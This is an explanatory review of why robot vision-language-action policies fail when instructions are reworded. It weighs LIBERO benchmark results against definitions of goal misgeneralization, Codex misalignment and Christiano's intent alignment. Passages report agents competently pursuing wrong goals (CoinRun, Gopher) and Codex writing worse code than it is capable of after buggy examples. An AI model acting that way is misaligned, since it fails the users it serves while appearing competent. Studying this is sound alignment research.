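# Wording sensitivity in instruction-following systems: failed understanding or a wrong goal?

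## What can go wrong when an instruction is reworded?

An instruction-following system is a trained system that takes its task from a natural-language instruction. Wording sensitivity is its tendency to carry out a task under one phrasing but fail under another that asks for the same thing. The robot policy π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is an extreme example. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) had it operate a simulated stove. It succeeded in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". They ran each phrase once on each of 50 scene layouts, so 2% is one successful run.

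That number doesn't show what happened in the failed runs or why. The simulator scores a run only on whether the stove is on at any step before a time limit. In the other 49 runs, the arm may have hung in the air, reached for the knob and missed, or successfully carried out some other task. Watts and Cui leave the cause open and write that finding it would be the most valuable result of such research. Perhaps the policy could not understand the new wording, or could not act on it. Or perhaps it never had the goal its users thought it had, and the familiar words or scene triggered the right behaviour regardless of what the sentence meant.

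### Policies, demonstrations and the LIBERO benchmarks

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's observations and an instruction into actions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write it as π(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given the current observation o and the instruction l, which stays the same for the whole run. Most policies in this literature are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and train it further to output movements. They hope the robot will inherit the model's command of language, including its tolerance for different phrasings.

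The further training is usually imitation. People record demonstrations of a task, attach a sentence to them, and adjust the network until its actions match the recorded ones. Each task often has just one such sentence, its canonical instruction. *CoTinyVLA* (2026), which describes a small VLA model, counts 40 base instructions across four whole sets of training tasks. A policy could get its training error close to zero by treating each sentence as an arbitrary label, because this training doesn't require it to know that a stove is also a cooktop.

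Most of the controlled evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, which *LIBERO* (2023) introduced for research on robots that keep learning over their lifetime. It has 130 tabletop tasks, such as putting a moka pot on a stove, and most evaluations use four suites of ten tasks each. Zhou and colleagues point out that each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and success check as the matching training task, and only the objects' starting positions shift slightly. A score of 97% therefore measures performance on only one phrasing per task, the one the policy trained on.

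Three later variants of LIBERO change more than that. In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 paraphrases, which reword an instruction without changing the requested task. They sorted them into 43 types, which vary the wording for the action ("pick up") separately from the wording for the object ("the stove" becomes "the cooktop"). All the paraphrases are for LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that start from the same scene and differ only in their instructions. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 paraphrases change only the action wording, 259 only the object wording, and 2,963 both. That paper's training data for the same suite consist of 428 demonstrations, about 43 for each canonical instruction.

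Some paraphrases stray much further from the original instruction than others. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to move a black bowl from between a plate and a ramekin onto the plate. For this task, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) includes a mild paraphrase that replaces "pick up" with "retrieve" and "place it on" with "settle it onto". A more distant one opens with "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl" and never uses an imperative.

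The other two variants, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, combine changes in language with other changes. LIBERO-PRO alters objects, starting positions, instructions, surroundings and the task itself. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and sensor noise.

### How much success paraphrases cost

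*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) compared six publicly released systems. With the canonical instructions, their average success rates across the four LIBERO suites ranged from 96.5% to 98.1%. With the paraphrased instructions in LIBERO-Para, and no further training, they succeeded in 51.2% to 82.2% of runs. The paraphrases cover only LIBERO-Goal, so the table uses each system's score on that suite as the fairer baseline.

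| System | LIBERO-Goal, canonical wording (%) | LIBERO-Para (%) | Loss (points) | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7 | 82.2 | 15.5 | near-reproduction |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9 | 75.7 | 22.2 | awaiting verification |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 99.3 | 74.3 | 25.0 | faithful to protocol |
| π0.5 | 97.9 | 71.3 | 26.6 | faithful to protocol |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.4 | awaiting verification |
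| FastWAM | 96.5 | 51.2 | 45.3 | faithful to protocol |

Wang and colleagues allow strict comparisons only among the three systems whose runs followed the official protocol, so UnifoLM's small loss is provisional. The general level of the results looks reliable, though, because Kim and colleagues had earlier measured 71.4% for π0.5 and 76.0% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, within half a point of the newer figures.

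The size of the loss still depends on the policy and on the rewordings. *CoBoVLA* (2026) presents a policy that passes language to the action part through discrete codes. It reaches 81.1% on LIBERO-Para, 10.3 points below its score with canonical wording, though with only one run per paraphrase. The six systems in the table average 70.9% on LIBERO-Para but 84.3% under the language changes of LIBERO-Plus. Wang and colleagues state that such totals do not show why any single run failed.

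### The coin and the flipped view

In goal misgeneralization, a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

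In a capability failure, by contrast, the system cannot perceive, parse or carry out what the task needs in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a capability failure, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas incompetence risks only accidents.

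Rewording an instruction is like moving the coin in CoinRun. In every CoinRun training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" called for the same behaviour. Similarly, in every demonstration used to train a VLA model, the meaning of an instruction coincides with its exact words, and often with the look of the scene. A policy may therefore learn a wording-keyed target, which the surface form of the instruction selects, or a scene-keyed target, which the familiar scene selects regardless of the instruction.

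The analogy is imperfect because a user's wish reaches the policy only through a sentence, which the policy has to interpret before it can act. This difference causes most of the trouble later. If the policy misinterprets the sentence, it too may competently do the wrong thing.

### Five explanations and their predictions

A failure after rewording has at least five possible explanations. The simplest is breakdown, where the unfamiliar sentence makes the policy behave incoherently, like the agent with the flipped view. Another is misreading, where the policy interprets the instruction as a different task and does that one, perhaps very well.

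A policy may also understand a reworded instruction but fail to carry it out, even though the movement is the same one it performs without trouble under the canonical instruction. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, found this in GR00T N1.7. In their task, the instruction tells the robot which of two bowls to take by naming a landmark, the wooden cabinet. With five synonyms for the cabinet, the gripper came close to the correct bowl in 223 of 250 runs, but the policy finished the task in only 169. With the original word, it finished all 50 runs. Their experiment scores choice (which object the policy goes for) separately from completion (whether it finishes the task), while an ordinary success rate does not distinguish the two.

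The remaining explanations are that the target is tied to the wording or to the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from following a scene by recording where the gripper first closes. When the instruction changed in a familiar scene, the policies OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location for the scene's original task. The π family followed the new instruction, but mostly went to where the named object had been in training, even when the object had moved. The instruction therefore retrieved a location in the π policies, but this test alone cannot show whether that depended on the form of the words or their meaning.

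Older experiments provide evidence that some policies choose their actions from the scene rather than the instruction. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction about salad dressing with strings like "fdsgfdsgsd", and the policy still grasped the salad dressing. Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in scenes where training had always asked for the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. A policy that relies on the scene can still look robust to paraphrases because, as *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) notes, a paraphrase usually leaves the required movement unchanged.

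A target chosen from the scene alone cannot explain the losses on LIBERO-Para. All ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that ignored the words and always did the same thing would succeed on one task in ten, but these policies score above 96% with canonical wording. It also cannot explain the stove result, where the words clearly made a difference. The scene can still matter if unfamiliar words leave the policy without a target and it falls back on one suggested by the scene.

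Paraphrases alone are not enough to distinguish the explanations. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) holds the scene fixed and substitutes other valid targets, arbitrary nouns or unrelated sentences, because a successful run alone cannot show whether the policy followed the instruction or inferred the task from the scene. The two most relevant substitutions here are counterfactual instructions, which ask for a different, feasible task in the same scene, and nonce words, which are made-up words that replace real ones to test whether the policy uses meaning at all. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form, with a dagger marking the cells where misreading and a wording-keyed target predict the same behaviour.

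| Explanation | Paraphrase | Counterfactual instruction | Nonce word for the key noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | No recognizable task: the arm stalls or wanders | Success in another task's canonical wording, breakdown in unfamiliar wording | No recognizable task |
| Misreading | A different task, done competently † | Success in another task's canonical wording; in unfamiliar wording, possibly a wrong task, done competently † | A wrong task or no clear choice; across many words, real synonyms do better than nonce words |
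| Right reading, bad execution | The right object, but an unfinished task | The newly named object, perhaps with an unfinished task | No approach to the object that the missing word named |
| Wording-keyed target | A different task, done competently † | Success in another task's canonical wording; in unfamiliar wording, possibly a wrong task, done competently † | A wrong task or no clear choice; across many words, real synonyms do no better than nonce words |
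| Scene-keyed target | The scene's usual task, so success if that is the one requested | The scene's usual task, so failure | The scene's usual task |

The stove example shows how completely the two accounts overlap. The phrase "hot plate" contains the name of an object that appears in many LIBERO tasks. Suppose π0.5 had responded to "switch on the hot plate" by handling a plate (a hypothetical, since Watts and Cui published only success rates). On the misreading account, the policy was trying to follow the instruction but took "hot plate" for a kind of plate, which is a capability failure. On the wording-keyed account, the string "plate" had always triggered plate movements, regardless of what the instruction meant, which is goal misgeneralization. A recording of the arm would look identical in both cases.

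Nonce words can help distinguish a policy that generally reads for meaning but fails on one phrase from a policy keyed purely to wording, but only when tested across many words. The first should do better with real synonyms than with nonce words, while the second should find "cooktop" as unfamiliar as "blicket". In Kurihara and Sunamoto's cabinet task, the gripper came near the correct bowl in 223 of 250 runs with synonyms but only 4 of 150 with nonce words, which is strong evidence against a purely wording-keyed target in that task. For the one phrase that fails, however, the difference may disappear, because a synonym the policy cannot interpret gives it no more information than a nonce word does. The result can also vary from noun to noun within one policy. On another task in the same suite, GR00T N1.7 finished 32 of 250 runs with synonyms for "ramekin" and 107 of 151 with nonce words.

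## When is a misread instruction a wrong goal, and when a missing capability?

Suppose again that π0.5 had responded to "switch on the hot plate" by picking up a plate. This would be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, whatever made the policy choose the plate. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would be goal misgeneralization only if the policy was capable of doing what the user wanted, and it is hard to say whether that capability includes understanding the words "hot plate".

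### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that merely lacks capability. They took it from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which proposes that an observer can describe any system in two ways: as a device, by giving a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by naming something the system optimizes, from which the outputs follow. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe as an agent, because its mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes one short sentence.

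The two descriptions compete on how well they predict behaviour. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did in one run. Let R be a reward function that an agent might be maximizing and d a device. Before the run, the observer gives each reward function a prior probability η_agt(R) and each device a prior probability η_dev(d). Langosco and colleagues then define two mixtures:

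p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The agent mixture p_agt is the probability of a run τ if the system is pursuing some goal but the observer doesn't know which. The device mixture p_dev is the probability of the run if the system is only reacting to its inputs. In their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward is low in a test environment that differs from training, and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there. The first condition rules out success, and the second rules out incoherent behaviour. An observer can also use these quantities to guess which goal the policy is pursuing, since the probability of each goal R given the run is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

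Both priors are the observer's, which is why Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments, which surely include that of a robot arm guided by camera images. For VLA models, the definition is therefore more useful for thinking about a failed run than for calculating a probability.

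### A toy calculation

In this toy example, a gripper on a grid can move in four directions. The user wants the bowl, but the gripper goes five steps in a straight line to the plate, and none of those steps takes it towards the bowl.

The agent mixture has two equally likely goals, the bowl and the plate, and an agent takes the right step towards its goal with probability 0.8. An agent whose goal is the plate produces this path with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Multiplying by the prior of one half gives p_agt ≈ 0.16, since the bowl goal adds almost nothing. The device mixture contains only a device that moves at random, so p_dev = (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.001. The path is therefore about 170 times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The reward is also low, because the gripper went to the wrong object, so the run counts as goal misgeneralization.

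Suppose we add a device that replays this path regardless of what is on the table, with a prior of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the random device. The replay device produces this run with probability 1, so p_dev rises to just over 0.2, which is more than 0.16. This reverses the verdict, although the gripper did the same thing. With these numbers, any prior above about 0.16 for the replay device would reverse it.

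A prior of 0.2 on one path out of 1,024 would normally be far too high, but it is more reasonable for a policy that learned each LIBERO-Goal task by imitating dozens of demonstrations from nearly the same starting scene. Such a policy may plausibly have learned to repeat the movement in the demonstrations.

Further runs can distinguish the replay device from the agent, which the priors cannot do. Suppose the experimenter moves the start so that the direct route to the plate is five steps down instead of five steps to the right. If the gripper takes the new route, the replay device gives that path a probability of zero and p_dev falls to about 0.0008. The agent mixture still gives it about 0.16, which is about 200 times higher. If the gripper instead goes five steps to the right and stops over bare table, p_dev stays at about 0.2 and p_agt drops below 0.0001.

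Moving the plate while keeping the arm's starting position fixed tests whether the gripper was pursuing the plate, in which case it will follow the plate to its new position. If it goes to the old position instead, it may be replaying a path or pursuing a place, and only a new starting position can distinguish the two. The π policies described earlier mostly went to where the named object had been in training, so they would count as pursuing a location only if they still went there from a different starting position.

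Langosco and colleagues tested their definition in much this way on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths generated by rule rather than by a trained policy. The table gives the negative logarithm of each mixture, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour on the grid | Agent mixture, −log p_agt | Device mixture, −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's fixed training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
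| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new start unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classified all four correctly, though the wandering policy only narrowly. The result was clean partly because of the devices chosen. Each could detect only the kind of cell in front of it, so the test included no device that replays a whole path. Adding one would probably not have changed much, because every run began from a random start, and a fixed sequence of moves rarely leads from there to the right square.

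### How the sentence selects the target

For reworded instructions, a bigger problem is that the calculation scores the movement. In the hot-plate run, a competent move to the plate looks like an agent's whether the policy misread the sentence or never used its meaning. These two accounts differ about how the words "hot plate" led the policy to the plate. The definition by Langosco and colleagues has no term for that, so the run meets it on either account.

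The comparison between agents and devices can also be applied to how a policy interprets instructions, though Langosco and colleagues don't do this. The input is then the sentence, and the output is the task the policy attempts. The device is a table that assigns a task to each sentence, while the agent does whatever the speaker is asking for. The table needs only ten rows to cover the canonical instructions of LIBERO-Goal. Perfect scores with canonical wording therefore give no reason to prefer either description, as with the thermostat.

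Each paraphrase that the policy handles correctly favors the other description, because it adds a row to the table without making that description longer. A table of whole sentences would have to be very long to match π0.5's results on LIBERO-Para, but a table keyed to single words could still be short, since many of the paraphrases keep the object's name from training. Success with new names for objects is therefore much better evidence that the policy reads for meaning than success with new verbs.

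### Where the capability clause comes from

Shah and colleagues considered Langosco and colleagues' definition too broad because it doesn't require the system to be able to do what was intended. If the system can't pursue the intended goal in the test setting, they would call the result a capability failure, even if the system competently does something else.

Their own definition of goal misgeneralization has two components, capability and consistency with a goal. A model is capable of a task X in a setting Y if tuning it to do X well in Y is quick compared with learning X from scratch. Tuning may mean a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires,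 but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The definition doesn't require the model to represent either goal internally.

Shah and colleagues also list three criteria for a convincing example. The model behaves well in training but badly in the new setting, without further training. It still shows clear capabilities there. It also scores close to the best possible on some non-trivial task in the new setting.

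They took the idea of capability as quick tuning from Chen and colleagues (2021), whose *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues look for problems that won't go away as models get better. They give sufficient conditions for calling a model misaligned with its user's intent: it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of both outputting A and distinguishing when the user wants A from when the user wants B. "Capable" covers latent abilities, which experimenters may bring out by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training, or by editing the model directly, as long as the technique draws on abilities already in the model and doesn't add new ones. Alternatively, the model counts as capable of A if it can do another task known to require A.

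Chen and colleagues applied these conditions to Codex. They gave it programming problems preceded by three solved examples, which were either correct or contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. They concluded that Codex could write better code than it did after buggy examples, because it did so after correct ones. They did not measure whether Codex could distinguish what the user wanted, but assumed that it could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction.

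When someone rewords an instruction to a robot, the dispute is over its ability to tell what the user wants. A policy has little except the sentence to distinguish a user who wants the stove on from one who wants a plate moved. Chen and colleagues therefore count reading the request as a capability, and they treat a policy as having it if a little training would bring it out.

They also considered an objection that applies with more force to robots. Buggy examples might have been so unusual that Codex really couldn't write good code after them. They thought this unlikely to matter much because the training code came from GitHub, which contains plenty of bad code. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a VLA model trained with only one sentence per task. Its underlying vision-language model has probably been trained on many uses of "hot plate", but the part that produces actions may never have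 had to act on the phrase.

The table shows how the hot-plate run fares under the three definitions.

| Definition | Must the system be able to do what the user wants? | Must it pursue another goal? | Verdict on the hot-plate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Chen and colleagues | Yes, and it must be able to tell that the user wants it | No | Misaligned only if the policy can tell this request from one about a plate |
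| Goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues | No | Yes, shown by p_agt > p_dev | Goal misgeneralization, whether or not the policy misread the words |
| Goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues | Yes, if necessary after quick tuning | Yes, shown by good performance on a non-trivial task | Open until someone decides whether reading the phrase is one of the required capabilities |

### Is reading the instruction a capability?

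If the ability to connect an unfamiliar phrase to the stove is a required capability, and a policy must have it before any tuning, then a policy with a target tied to specific wording lacks it almost by definition. Its failures under paraphrase would all be capability failures, and this kind of goal misgeneralization could never occur.

Some of the literature supports this strict view. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure by changing the contrast of the image an agent receives. A paraphrase similarly changes a sentence's appearance but not its content. Shah and colleagues give a toy example of an assistant that books flights by weighing cost, number of stops and whether a flight is at night. It is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because changing the three weights could make it do so, but it isn't capable of choosing the itinerary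 with the fewest daytime flights, because that would need a feature it doesn't have. By the same reasoning, a policy with no link between "hot plate" and the stove is incapable of obeying the request.

But the strict view would also rule out the standard examples of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues introduce CoinRun by writing that the agent might not recognize the coin in a new place, and they found that the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the reward that the agent's network predicted. If recognizing the coin as the thing to fetch were a required capability, CoinRun would be a capability failure too. Shah and colleagues are no stricter in their other examples. They suggest that an image classifier that relied on rulers in photographs of skin lesions had the misgeneralized goal of detecting rulers. They list its capability as detecting image features and don't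 require that it could recognize a tumour. One could equally say that a policy that responds to the string "plate" can detect words but has the wrong goal of following them.

The opposite choice is to count a policy as capable if brief tuning teaches it to follow the phrase, but that test is much too easy to pass. A policy that already switches on the stove in every canonical run only has to connect a new phrase to a movement it knows, which should take far less training than learning the movement from scratch. Almost any failure to parse a phrase would then count as a failure despite capability.

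A few demonstrations could probably teach the same policy to switch on the stove when told to "switch on the blicket", where "blicket" is a made-up word. By the quick-tuning test, the policy was therefore capable of obeying that instruction all along, though nobody would claim that it understood "blicket" before the tuning taught it the word. Success after tuning on "hot plate" likewise doesn't show whether the tuning taught the policy the word or connected it to something the policy already knew.

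Barnes (2021) restated the Codex definition in *Call for research on evaluating alignment* and received several similar objections. One reply under the post admits that there is no precise criterion for how much fine-tuning can be done before it adds knowledge instead of revealing it. Another warns that single cases are weak evidence that a model can distinguish what users want, because even a random classifier will get some of them right. The definition also counts a model as capable of one task if it can do another task that requires the first. One commenter objected that an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can never know that the second task really requires the first.

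For rewording, the made-up word at least provides a baseline. If a policy needed five demonstrations to learn "cooktop" and fifty to learn "blicket" (hypothetical numbers), the difference would be evidence that it already had some of the meaning of "cooktop" and had failed to use it. If both took fifty, tuning would show only that the policy can learn labels. Equal numbers still wouldn't prove that the meaning was absent, because, as a commenter on Barnes's post points out, knowledge can exist in a part of a model that isn't connected to the part producing the output, so that fine-tuning fails to bring it out.

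This comparison seems a better reading of "capable" than either extreme, because it requires more than the ability to learn a phrase but less than the ability to obey it already. An awkward consequence is that a policy that depends entirely on wording, and learns synonyms no faster than nonsense, counts as incapable of reading. Its failure is therefore a capability failure under the definition by Shah and colleagues. Anyone who still wants to call it a wrong goal has to use the definition by Langosco and colleagues, which has no capability clause.

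### Does a coherent alternative goal settle it?

The definition by Shah and colleagues also requires that the behaviour be consistent with a different goal. This rules out a breakdown, because an arm that jerks about is doing no recognizable task. It also rules out the policy that reaches the right bowl and then drops it, because its behaviour suggests the goal that the user intended.

How much this requirement excludes depends on which goals an observer will accept. An arm that hangs motionless performs perfectly if its goal is to stay still. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a non-trivial task, and the agents-and-devices calculation can do something similar by giving contrived goals low prior probability. Both methods still depend on the observer's judgement. Orseau and colleagues' calculation favours describing a simulated wall-following system as a device that turns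 when it meets a wall, though they note that one may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls.

The requirement doesn't help with the hot-plate run, because a policy that competently handles a plate has a coherent alternative goal on both accounts. The maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues contain a similar ambiguity without any language. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An observer can describe the agent as having the goal of reaching yellow things or as mistaking the gem for what it was trained to find, because its path through the maze is the same in both cases.

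Shah and colleagues classify a comparable language-model failure as a wrong goal. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask the user for. The prompt also told it to give the answer once all values were known. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues attribute this to a misgeneralized goal of asking at least one question before answering. They could equally have described it as a failure to understand the instruction about known values, but they list only asking questions and doing arithmetic as the relevant capabilities.

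A larger set of instructions can make the alternative goal more specific. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, and one sentence in one scene is a very small setting. It supports the goal "handle the plate", which is consistent with both accounts. An experimenter could widen the setting by adding phrases that contain the word "plate", such as "heating plate" and "cooking plate", and others that don't, such as "hob" and "cooktop". A policy that follows the string should handle the plate whenever the phrase contains that word. A policy that reads for meaning but has one wrong entry in its vocabulary should fail only on "hot plate". But a policy that reads for meaning and habitually misunderstands compound nouns would behave like the string-follower on all of these phrases. The alternative goal therefore narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle whether the policy misread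 the instruction or had the wrong goal.

### Misunderstanding someone while trying to help

If a human assistant brought the wrong dish, most people would not say the assistant had the wrong goal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano built his definition of alignment on this intuition. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An aligned assistant may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what the operator wants at the moment. Better knowledge would improve the assistant without making it more aligned.

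Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because he believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Buying apples doesn't match what the operator wants, but the assistant is still trying to get what the operator wants, and Christiano's definition relies on this second description. Philosophers call it the *de dicto* reading, in contrast to the *de re* reading, which concerns the particular thing the operator in fact wants. He regards a definition based on the *de re* reading as defensible but less useful, because it would include many problems he considers less urgent.

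On this view, a policy that misread "hot plate" while trying to obey would be aligned but would have failed for lack of competence, whereas a policy that moved plates whenever the string "plate" appeared would not have been trying to obey. The definitions based on behaviour had trouble drawing this distinction. It depends entirely on the word "trying", and Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply ideas like intention or motive to an AI system.

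"Trying" has an obvious meaning for a human assistant, because the assistant has beliefs about the operator that are separate from the operator's instruction. A VLA model trained to match recorded demonstrations may not have such beliefs. One could say that it is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Chen and colleagues make a similar suggestion about Codex, that it is better described as "trying" to continue its prompt than as trying to help. A robot policy would likewise be trying to produce the movement that goes with the input in the demonstrations. But Christiano rejects any general rule that equates a system's motives with its training objective. He notes that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to conclude that humans are motivated to maximize it.

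Another possibility is to say that a policy is "trying to obey" if an observer can predict it better by assuming that it does what speakers mean than by assuming that it follows a table of words and targets. This is the comparison made earlier between sentences and tasks, so it also depends on priors. It makes trying a matter of degree, since the same policy may be easier to predict from meaning for some nouns and from wording for others. GR00T N1.7 may be such a policy, because it does well on synonyms for "cabinet" and poorly on synonyms for "ramekin".

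Perhaps the most demanding meaning is that the system treats the sentence as evidence of what the operator wants. Christiano expects an aligned AI to try to clarify this, and to decide whether to ask by weighing how important the choice is, how sure it is already and how annoying the question would be. If a policy can't ask questions, the operator can still give it more evidence, for example by adding "I want to heat a pan on it" to the request about the hot plate. This points to the stove without using any word from its canonical instruction. The hint should help a policy that infers what the operator wants, but would only be more unfamiliar text to a policy that relies on wording. Success with the hint would therefore be evidence that the policy makes this inference. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a policy trained on short commands may break down on any longer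 input.

Critics of the essay have asked where misunderstanding ends and a wrong goal begins. A system that infers people's wishes from their behaviour, but starts from false assumptions about how people behave, may arrive at an entirely wrong account of what they want and pursue it with great skill. By Christiano's definition it might still be trying to do what they want, and it is hard to say how mistaken it must be before it counts as optimizing something unrelated. The critics conclude that intent alignment depends partly on how an observer interprets an algorithm. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise and expects a more exact concept to replace it.

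He also writes that if an assistant can't recognize or communicate with the operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. A policy that learned ten commands from recordings and can't ask a question or take a correction is close to that case. There may be no fact about whether such a policy was trying to obey, but experiments can still measure which features of a sentence change the policy's behavior.

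## What must be ruled out before a success rate under rewording means anything?

A success rate under rewording can mislead in two ways. It may drop because the "paraphrase" describes a different task or could refer to either of two objects on the table, in which case the policy may have made no error. The rate may also hold steady because the policy never used the instruction and would have succeeded under any wording.

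### Paraphrases that change the task

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, the language model Claude Opus 5 reworded the instructions for 40 LIBERO tasks and was supposed to keep every object, spatial relation and goal the same. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each rewrite with the original and rejected it if a robot following it might have to do anything different. This comparison and a numerical similarity check together removed about 6% of 2,000 candidates. One rejected rewrite changed the instruction from placing an object to dropping it.

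One of the researchers then read the 240 paraphrases used in the robot runs and judged that 78 of them, or 32%, changed the task. A paraphrase passed only if doing exactly what the training instruction asked would also mean doing exactly what the paraphrase asked. The researcher was the only judge, knew the study's hypotheses but not which type of rewrite each sentence was, and recorded no reasons.

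Removing the 78 bad paraphrases hardly changed the estimates. On LIBERO-Spatial, whose tasks differ only in which black bowl the robot must move, paraphrasing lowered the OpenVLA policy's success rate by 38.0 points before the removal and 35.7 after. On LIBERO-Goal, the drop shrank from 36.8 to 31.8 points for OpenVLA, from 10.4 to 8.6 for its variant OpenVLA-OFT, and from 7.2 to 7.1 for π0.5. Every re-scored estimate stayed inside its original 95% interval. The intervals are too wide to exclude a shift of a few points, but bad paraphrases don't seem to account for most of the loss.

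A policy that reads for meaning should do the original task less often when a paraphrase describes a different task, so the rejected paraphrases are also informative. On LIBERO-Goal, success rates did fall more on the rejected paraphrases than on the accepted ones, by 55.8 points against 31.8 for OpenVLA and 17.3 against 8.6 for OpenVLA-OFT. The paper concludes that the policies follow the changes in meaning. That conclusion seems too strong, because success would also fall if the rejected paraphrases were harder to parse, and only 52 runs per policy used them.

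Over all suites, human judgements of whether a rewrite still asked for the same task didn't predict OpenVLA's losses (a rank correlation of 0.00). Similarity to the training wording did, with a correlation of 0.36 for shared letter sequences and 0.47 for a numerical measure of sentence meaning. OpenVLA's losses therefore followed how far the sentence had moved from its training form. Differences between the types of rewrite explain part of this correlation, and π0.5 shows no such pattern.

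A paraphrase that seems equivalent in text may still be ambiguous in a particular scene. Watts and Cui compared phrases that differ by a single edit and found 23 sets in which π0.5's best and worst phrases differed significantly, by at least 18 points. They discarded eight by hand because a general noun such as "bottle" or "stand" could match more than one object in view and the ambiguous phrase did worse, so the robot might reasonably have chosen the other object. They kept sets in which the ambiguous phrase did better.

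Chance must also be ruled out. One study tested 426 pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of tests, and estimated that about 21 pairs (5%) would look significant by luck. For tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, far more than luck would produce. For other tasks, only 5% did, which is about the rate expected by luck.

### Policies that don't need the instruction

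Watts and Cui also report a stable success rate that is hard to interpret. On LIBERO tasks outside its fine-tuning data, π0.5 succeeded in 52% of runs with canonical instructions, 50% with natural rewordings and 48% with deliberately convoluted ones. On tasks it had trained on, convoluted wording cut success from 97% to 47%. Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 attends to language only where it was trained to. But its success rate on the unfamiliar tasks would also be stable if it understood all three kinds of wording equally well.

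In LIBERO-Plus, rewording lowered the success rates of ten policies by 25.3 points on average, the second smallest loss among the seven kinds of change tested. To find out why the loss was relatively small, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. They report a significant loss only on LIBERO-Long, which has longer tasks. They conclude from this and the tomato-sauce test described earlier that these policies largely ignore language and behave more like vision-action models.

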